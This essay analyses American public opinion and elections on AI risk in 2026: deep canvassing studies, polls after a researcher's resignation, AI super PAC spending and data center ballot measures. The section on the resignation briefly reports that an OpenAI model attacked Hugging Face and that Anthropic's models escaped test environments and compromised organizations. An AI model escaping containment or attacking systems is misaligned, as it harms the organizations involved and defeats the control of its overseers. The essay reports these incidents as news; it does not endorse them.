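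For Bores, the request at the end of the conversation may have helped more than the argument before it. A campaign that knows who its supporters are can remind them to vote, and Smith noted that more than 70 percent of people do not vote. The dispute over what voters meant by "control" would also matter less for winning the seat, since a supporter adds one vote whether they turn out because of Palantir, Trump's donors or a fear of extinction. The reason matters a great deal to advocates who want to build an issue public around AI risk, because only voters who fear extinction are likely to follow them to another candidate.

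*On Canvassing*, an essay about the 2024 presidential election, accepts that brief conversations might decide a very close state if thousands of volunteers each swayed one voter. But it says very few people change their behavior after a quick talk, and it argues for spending on year-round local organizing instead.

Researchers have had better results with deep canvassing, a longer conversation in which the canvasser asks about the voter's experiences, listens without judging and tells a personal story in return. A celebrated early study of the method, published in 2014, reported lasting changes in opinion on same-sex marriage, but the journal *Science* retracted it after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found signs that the data were not genuine.

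Broockman and Kalla then ran a real test, published as *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Fifty-six canvassers visited 501 voters in South Florida and talked with them for about ten minutes, either about prejudice against transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. Voters who talked about prejudice were less prejudiced afterward, and the difference lasted at least three months.

A later paper by the same pair, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), helps show that exchanging stories matters. In an experiment on attitudes toward immigrants, canvassers who used only arguments did not change voters' attitudes. Those who used the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the voter produced a small change that lasted at least four months.

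The conversations about AI on Manhattan sidewalks consisted mostly of argument. The volunteer shared a feeling and asked whether the voter felt it too, which is a step toward deep canvassing, but then explained what the companies were doing wrong. People can more easily exchange stories about a lost job or a child's attachment to a chatbot than about a catastrophe that has not happened. Deep canvassing has also mostly addressed prejudice against groups of people, and a voter who becomes more sympathetic to immigrants may not change their choice between two Democrats.

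Bores's volunteers could have run a simple experiment comparing three openings, about losing control of AI, about jobs and about the Trump donor. They could have drawn one at random for each person who stopped and counted how many left their names. Calling those people back a week later, with the same question about which issue mattered most to their vote, would have shown whether any of the openings had raised the salience of AI. Comparing the people they stopped with those they did not would have been harder, because nobody has a list of who will walk past a street corner.

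## The surge of attention in September 2026

On the evening of September 8, 2026, eleven weeks after Alex Bores's defeat, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon posted a warning about AI risk on the social network X. By X's count, the post received 159 million views in about two days. Bores's volunteers had raised the same danger with voters, but could reach only a few an hour.

### The resignation and the replies

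Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

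Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His reply drew another 41 million views, as Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

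Neither message was new. Another safety researcher had left Anthropic in February and drawn little attention, and Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that people became more receptive to such warnings during 2026, when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face and AI solved a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Newton adds that Anthropic's own models had broken out of test environments and compromised at least three organizations. Coxon's warning was also hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, since he was giving up his job, and Hubinger confirmed it while still working for the company.

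Hall (2026) reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that some security specialists thought the known incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

The day after the post, Anthropic said it had hired METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate escapes by Anthropic's models. By September 12 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

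Politicians from both parties were already taking action on AI. At the start of the month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and seek international agreements. On September 10, news broke that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless". The resignation gave both efforts a larger audience, but Sanders and Casar had acted before it, and Hawley was responding to the earlier attack.

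President Trump played down the alarm and argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. He then met AI executives at the White House on September 29 and said within days that several companies had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreement was voluntary and had no penalty for violations, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

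### How much attention, and for how long

Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next afternoon, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it within hours, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). The post gained about 55 million more views over the following day, so interest in the post itself was already slowing. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views and may not have read the post.

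The story lasted longer than the post because the companies' chief executives joined in. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults from September 17 to 20, 69 percent said they had kept up with reports that leading AI firms wanted to slow down (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even a much lower figure would be high for a dispute about AI policy.

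Attention to AI risk soared in September 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described this as a surge in "public salience" (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*). But in October, a month after the resignation, no more than 3 percent of voters named AI as the most important problem or the issue deciding their vote.

Organized protest continued into November. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement accusing the company of taking severe risks, and more than 1,000 people signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Investors still bought more than $81 billion of shares, a record. The signatures show that committed people remained active, but they are weak evidence of whether everyone else was still paying attention.

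### The Politico poll

*Politico* commissioned its poll from Public First, a London firm separate from the American campaign group Public First Action. The firm surveyed 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate. Together they make up the 63 percent who, in *Politico*'s words, saw "a real possibility" of destruction. Another 22 percent saw very little risk or none. Landymore's headline describes the majority as "terrified", but only 37 percent rated the risk above moderate. The 17 percent who answered "almost certain" went further than Hubinger, who had said only that the chance was above 10 percent,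 though some of them may just have meant that they were very worried.

About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. So the critics who called such warnings marketing in 2023 had persuaded a sizable minority at most.

The table compares people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, except in the last row, which compares Republicans with Democrats.

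| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| AI is "good enough", so pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% | 14 points |
| Keep developing it for the benefits | 31% | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Would stop if they were building AI and saw signs it could destroy humanity | 62% | 55% | 66% | 11 points |

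The last row comes from *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026). The question asked people to imagine that they had already seen signs of catastrophe, so it is more surprising that 38 percent would carry on than that 62 percent would stop. Wilkins nonetheless takes the result to mean that most Americans would end the whole AI buildout if they could.

Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4. But the gap between the two groups on pausing was only 4 points wider than their gap on the danger itself, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Mentioning AI's benefits did little to divide people who agreed about the risk.

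### When the question mentions a rival

Respondents were more divided when *Politico*'s pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries. Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

That division existed before the resignation. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. This 20-point gap is twice the gap between Trump and Harris voters on the danger of AI. Age may explain part of the 20-point gap, since people 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to give that answer.

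A worry about AI can turn into a dispute between political parties without anyone becoming less worried. Suppose two voters both see a moderate risk of catastrophe. The first wants AI companies to slow down because they would make fewer dangerous mistakes. The second expects China to continue whatever America does and fears a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one, so for this voter the danger is a reason to hurry. The two would give similar answers to a poll that asked only about the danger, but opposite answers to a poll about slowing down.

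Party leaders can then tell supporters which of these conclusions their side should hold. Trump has done so repeatedly, describing AI as a race for "global dominance". Pew points out that Joe Biden also wanted to keep advanced AI away from China, so the argument is not inherently Republican. It had become more closely tied to Trump because he was the president using it to argue against a slowdown.

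The split was less even in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Those respondents could rank safety first and still hope to stay ahead. *Politico* asked respondents to accept the possibility of losing the lead, which is a harder choice and closer to the one Congress would face.

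Most people accept slower AI progress if nobody mentions a rival country. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Advocates of a slowdown therefore have a reason to propose treaties along with domestic rules. Engagious's focus groups suggest that even conservatives who distrust China may support such a treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the government seek one, but conservatives may care more that its two sponsors are on the left.

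### The October poll on Trump and Congress

Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters for six days ending on October 5. Fifty-seven percent said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

The word "risks" was broad, so a voter who faulted the administration could have been thinking only of jobs. Eighty-four percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition and 60 percent for illegal immigration. Sixty-two percent worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, 商傳媒 reported.

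Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, but only a third of Republicans faulted the administration. At least 28 percent of Republicans therefore wanted stricter rules but did not blame Trump for the lack of them.

Many of them may not have known where Trump stood. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16 about whether they put safety or innovation first, and which they thought Trump put first. The margin of error was 4 points.

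| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I put safety first | 73% | 80% | 7 points |
| Trump puts innovation first | 42% | 63% | 21 points |
| Trump puts safety first | 28% | 3% | 25 points |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 42% | 10% | 32 points |

Republicans were as likely to have no opinion of Trump's AI policy as to approve of it. People cannot follow a party cue they have not noticed, so the small gap on safety does not show that Republicans would resist such a cue. Trump also sent mixed signals, dismissing the warnings but later praising the companies' promise of audits. If he campaigned steadily against a slowdown, more Republicans would learn his position, and the 7-point gap might widen as the gap on global warming did after 1997.

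### What the polls can say about the resignation's effect

In August, 36 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative effect on society. In September, after the resignation, 39 percent did. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53 percent in September.

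These comparisons make a very large shift in general opinion unlikely. They cannot rule out a shift in beliefs about extinction, because neither question was about extinction. *Politico* did ask about it, but its poll began five days after Coxon's post, so there is no comparable earlier figure for the 63 percent who saw "at least a moderate risk". In an earlier poll by The Argument (2026), 27 percent called extinction "likely", which is a different standard, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a change in opinion.

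Even a clear rise would not have shown that Coxon caused it, because OpenAI's staff had published their own warnings the weekend before and Amodei's essay followed within days. A pollster already interviewing people that week could have compared those who answered just before the post with those who answered just after, when little else had changed. Interviewing the same people again a month later would have shown whether any effect lasted. To see whether the event divided the parties, the pollster would also have needed to report results for Republicans and Democrats separately in both rounds.

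Trump's approval ratings on AI are no better evidence of a turning point. Raw Story reported that CNN analyst Harry Enten put Trump's net approval on AI (approval minus disapproval) at about minus 25 in March and minus 34 in mid-September. The drop could have happened at any point in those six months. In November, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found 26 percent approving and 56 percent disapproving, a net of minus 30, though figures from different pollsters are not strictly comparable.

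### The charge that neither party acted

Wilkins argues that neither party was willing to use the public's distrust of AI companies before the November elections, because politicians feared the industry's campaign money. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party's ability to manage the technology.

Some politicians, including Sanders, Casar and Hawley, had acted. The charge fits party leaders better, but fear of the industry is only one explanation for their caution. The House was in recess until November, so Congress could hardly have passed a law in the weeks after the resignation. Trump also favored rapid development, which gave Republican leaders a reason to hold back even if they didn't fear the companies.

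Wilkins also claims that a pro-AI presidential candidate would be "crushed" by an anti-AI one. That would be true only if people based their votes on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about AI risk, said in October that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, most Americans' main concern. A party leader reading the same polls could conclude that the party would lose few votes by staying silent on AI, while a firm position might divide its supporters over China.

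## Campaign money and data centers in the 2026 midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Super PACs devoted to AI spent more than $70 million to influence the result. The same day, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI.

### Three strategies

Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores in New York, wants a light national AI law to replace the states' rules. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that funds allies in both parties and spends heavily against opponents, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

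Public First wants binding rules for the most advanced AI, which its leaders think could be catastrophic. They think both parties have to take up the issue, so one of its committees supports Democrats and another supports Republicans.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attacked candidates over their ties to the AI industry. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), their supporters think the main problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI companies. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic".

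| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its researchers | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| Whom they backed or attacked | Backed more than 25 Republicans and more than 15 Democrats | Backed candidates in both parties | Attacked nine Republicans and one Democrat |
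| General-election results | Lost three competitive races, won mostly safe seats | Democrats won, Republicans mostly lost | All ten targets lost |

Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, but Sledge reports that the company barred the group from spending its money on elections. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman canceled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

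Gage credits the two attack groups with 11 wins out of 11, which counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups attacked him. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. A swing toward Democrats cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Some Democrats had complained that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

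Leading the Future did a little better than its three defeats suggest. It spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in a North Carolina Republican primary, which she won. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that she lost the general election after Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her. Leading the Future's largest defeat was in South Carolina, where its Senate candidate, Darline Graham, lost to Democrat Annie Andrews.

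Leading the Future, though, mostly avoided close contests and spent its roughly $10 million for the general election largely in safe seats, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). A network can build a high win rate this way without influencing any outcomes. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

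### Why the totals differ

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission what they spend for or against particular candidates. According to Gage, AI super PACs had reported $72.3 million in such spending by November 6. Leading the Future's side, the industry's main network, spent $27.9 million. Public First, the attack groups and their allies, which support stricter rules, spent $44.4 million, about 59% more.

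Other published totals cover different groups or periods. One is in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan, from White's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
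| $48 million | Groups and individual donors favoring AI safety, by mid-October | Curi |
| $29 million | Groups favoring faster AI development, by late October | Rouhandeh |

Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, so the largest figure is a poor measure of AI spending. The $48 million figure came from an analysis given to Axios and includes donations by individual researchers, which reports of super PAC spending leave out. Guardrails Alliance's own figure of $11.7 million is the amount it had raised, not spent. Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it started, several times what it spent on candidates.

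Spending estimates differ even for a single race. Estimates of what Leading the Future and its allies spent on Graham range from $3.2 million in the filings Gage used to $4.8 million in press reports. Some counts probably include committees or stages of the campaign that others omit.

By every count, the money went mainly to primaries. Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending by the two big networks on Bores's race alone. As of late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' spending on candidates had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. But a network that wants grateful members of Congress would have reason to favor primaries in safe seats even if AI were popular, because the winners are almost certain to take office.

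### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their advertisements "largely avoided" AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). A network trying to elect a friendly candidate can use whatever message wins votes, so if it succeeds, it may change how Congress votes on AI without making voters think about AI.

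The attack groups wanted voters to think about AI. Guardrails Alliance ran advertisements in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California about candidates' positions on AI. In Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania, Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' records on AI.

Democratic candidates also aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising spending, just behind foreign policy. For almost half of the most competitive House races, the party's campaign committee posted suggested messages about AI or data centers on its website, where outside groups could read them. One line of attack was that Republicans had "backed a bill to give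 data center developers $80b in tax breaks".

Candidates attacked their opponents personally over data centers. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. According to Lundry (2026) in *Data Center Doldrums*, a Republican campaign memo in August had reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

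Republicans sometimes used the same attack. A Trump-backed super PAC criticized Democrats for their links to data centers, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

These advertisements were about taxes, corporate influence and everyday harms, but an advertisement in Montana showed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Whoever paid for it apparently thought the warning was worth broadcasting in a state that usually votes Republican. Christiano is also a researcher, unlike the company executives whose warnings had failed to move conservatives in Engagious's focus groups.

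Nobody has published a measurement of what viewers thought of it. Aaron Flint, a Republican whom Leading the Future supported and Guardrails Alliance attacked, lost the race for one of Montana's two House seats, which was still too close to call the next morning. A small effect could matter in a race that close, but so could the national swing toward Democrats.

### Public First and the two parties

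At first, Public First's results look like a test of whether advocates can build support in both parties. The table shows the candidates whose results Gage lists.

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
| Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas), Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

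Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans "did not pay off this year", but a group that chose these nine candidates for reasons unrelated to AI would have had much the same record. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats had gained 43 House seats and seven Senate seats by November 6. In a survey of about 79,500 people, 44 percent of voters said they had used their House vote to express opposition to Trump.

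Suppose the national mood shifted every race six points toward the Democrats, and Public First's support added one point to a candidate's margin. A Republican in an evenly divided district would lose by five points instead of six, and a Democrat in a similar district would win by seven instead of six. The same candidates would win if the support had no effect or reduced each candidate's margin by a point.

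The same pattern held for Leading the Future, which was on the other side of the AI debate. The Republicans it supported in competitive races lost, while Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it also supported, won the seat that Singer was seeking with Public First's support. The candidates' parties would have helped to predict that result, unlike their support from either network.

Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

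Comparing candidates of the same party would be more informative. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. That counts against the idea that the issue won seats, but candidates in harder races may have been more willing to advertise on it. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to gain by opposing them.

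Because Public First's advertisements mostly avoided AI, its defeats also do not show whether conservative voters would support a Republican who campaigned on AI risk. In Alabama, Marques won his Republican primary after the network spent $960,000 to help him, so its money did not prevent his nomination. His supporters may not have known why the network spent it.

Public First's spending on Republicans could still be useful, because Democrats will not have the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. But Ricketts, the only Republican on the list whom it backed successfully, owes it little. Public First spent $263,000 on his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

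### Forty of 41 votes against the industry

Voters sided with restricting data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures about them that Ballotpedia counted. They approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

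Lundry, who ran a tracker of the results, counted 47 measures and 46 victories for restriction. Both counts include Harwood and the 13 rejected proposals, so the difference is six additional restrictive measures that passed.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted seven in Illinois. Most of the communities were small. Lundry's 47 measures drew about 260,000 votes, or roughly 5,500 each. But Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, also voted to keep its ban. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered signatures to force a vote on the city council's rezoning of 546 acres of rural land for data centers. About 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

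Places like Wilmington are not typical. Communities vote on data centers when a developer has proposed one or when residents are already organizing against them, so the results exaggerate how strongly the average American feels. But national surveys also show opposition. In the CBS News exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community. Majorities of Democrats (87 percent), independents (78 percent) and Republicans (62 percent) were opposed, as were majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas.

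Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at an event Mills covered that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly on the measures. Lundry's averages show that the content of a measure made more difference.

| What voters were deciding | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers at all (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| A particular project | 6 | 79% |
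| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Approval procedures that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

In a national survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot.ai, the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, named by 23 percent. Fifteen percent named strain on the electric grid, 15 percent harms from AI, and 13 percent water use. Residents also complained about noise and lost land. According to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the votes continued a campaign against pollution that Black environmental organizers had waged for years.

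Some of the anger was about politicians ignoring voters. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said politicians who "aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves.

### Whether anger about data centers leads to AI risk

Some advocates hope that voters who start by opposing a data center will go on to question what companies are doing inside it. Persily argued that wider anxiety about AI had already influenced how people saw data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one particular thing. Someone who feels that way might be open to a warning about losing control of AI.

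The opposing view is that data centers draw political attention away from AI risk. Fighting them is an easy way for politicians to look tough on AI, and voters who have stopped a local project may feel that the problem is solved. Data centers also took up much of the limited news coverage and advertising time.

People who oppose data centers because of AI risk should oppose them everywhere, since an AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if a company had trained it in another state. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 65 percent opposed a data center in their own town and 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey, but only 40 percent opposed them nationally, with another 40 percent in favor. Much of the opposition is therefore about local effects. At most, the 40 percent who opposed data centers nationally could have been objecting to AI itself, and many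 of them probably had energy prices or water in mind.

Focus groups suggest the same. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard participants call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. These participants' concerns extended beyond the buildings to AI and the companies behind it, but they were about jobs and privacy, not catastrophe.

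A poll of about 500 likely voters each in Ohio and Iowa also hints that fights over data centers did not lead people to AI safety. If they had, support for safety rules should have been higher in Ohio, which had half of all the data center ballot measures. In both states, 67 percent preferred reasonable safety measures even if America did not always lead the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). Government safety tests before release were about equally popular, with 85 percent support in Iowa and 87 percent in Ohio. The comparison is weak because support was too high to rise much and most Ohioans had no measure on their ballot.

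There is even less evidence that data centers have displaced AI risk as a political issue. Without the dispute over data centers, Democrats would probably have run more advertisements about prices, not about extinction. Voters can also care about both. In Ohio, where people voted on data centers, nearly everyone polled wanted AI safety tests.

Campaigns against data centers and campaigns about AI risk have different goals. A town's ban on data centers does not bring about safety tests or a treaty, and a company can build elsewhere. But if enough places ban them, AI development could slow, whatever the voters intended. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity, as Hashim reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

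That possibility could also divide the opponents of AI companies. Liz Shuler leads the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, which was writing its own AI bill when she said that "data centers will be built." Mamo opposed a national ban because some places want the investment. A union member could support both safety testing and a new data center.

### What the 56 percent means

In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were an important factor in their vote for Congress, including 23 percent who called them crucial and 33 percent who called them a major factor. This seems to contradict the polls in which almost nobody puts AI first, such as Buchanan's own post-election survey, in which only 1 percent said AI had driven their vote.

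The questions explain most of the difference. NBC let people rate each issue separately, so they did not have to choose.

| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

These shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter considered almost four of the five issues a crucial or major factor. That rating is therefore weak evidence that an issue decides someone's vote.

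People also tend to report some influence when a pollster asks how much something influenced them. TrueDot tested this by asking a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33 percent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and may have welcomed a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point difference probably comes from the wording. If NBC's question inflated its answers by as much, the true figure would be about 32 percent.

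NBC also combined AI with data centers in its question and did not ask which way the issue had influenced people. A voter worried about electricity bills, a voter worried about extinction and a construction worker hoping for a job could all have called it a major factor.

Many voters who disliked data centers voted for their usual party. Most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed them still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

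Even a small group of voters focused on data centers could have mattered in close races. In the TrueDot survey, 3 percent of respondents named data centers as the most important issue in their vote. If Ohio was similar and all of those voters had switched from Husted to Brown, the margin would have moved by six points, slightly more than Brown's lead. But many of them must have been Democrats already, so data centers alone probably did not elect Brown.

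Reason makes the best case that the issue mattered more than such figures suggest. Voters' main complaint about data centers is their effect on electricity prices, and the cost of living was among voters' top concerns. Lundry agrees that the two issues overlap but concludes the opposite, calling the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the part "voters could see". On either reading, the 56 percent is evidence about everyday AI harms and has very little bearing on AI risk.

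### The new Congress and the parties

Democrats won at least 253 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats. Hashim expects them to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks that members of Congress will be less afraid of AI super PACs after Leading the Future's defeats, and that Republicans will be less afraid of Trump. The bill would still need votes from several Republican senators and the president's signature.

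The parties' elected officials were already divided on data centers before the election. *Newsweek* rated members of Congress from 1, most skeptical of AI, to 5, most enthusiastic. Rouhandeh reported that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but that ratings on AI as a whole divided less clearly by party. Democrats who opposed data centers won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

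Campaign spending and messaging also reinforced the division. By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Shaunna Thomas, who directs Guardrails Alliance, said Republican leaders were on the wrong side of most Americans and urged Democrats to step in "boldly". In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", which gave Republican voters a cue to associate regulation with the left. Gage describes the group as pro-AI and an ally of Leading the Future, although Axios reported when the group launched in March that it wanted tougher AI rules.

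In the October poll of Iowa and Ohio, voters had not yet settled on which party they trusted more on AI. Iowans were split at 43 percent for each party, and Ohioans preferred Republicans by 43 to 39 percent. Republican voters in both states favored safety measures over fewer regulations.

After the election, a Hart Research poll found that voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group, published the result, which does not show that the public trusts Democrats on AI in general. The NBC exit poll gave Democrats the advantage on every issue except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, 2026), so the Hart result also does not show that their advantage is specific to data centers.

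Democrats also disagree about what to do with their majority. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes one party insider as saying, "There is no plan." It describes progressives who want bans on new data centers and protection for workers, and business-friendly members who prefer agreements that share the benefits with local communities. Others want to start with popular measures such as limits on addictive features for children, or support the AI safety groups' demands for independent audits of advanced models.

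## Experiments on party labels and bipartisan framing

Elections and polls cannot isolate the effect of a party label. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost in November 2026, but so did many other Republicans. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies roughly the same way in 2024 and very differently by 2026, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have caused that split, but the companies and the news about them also changed in that time.

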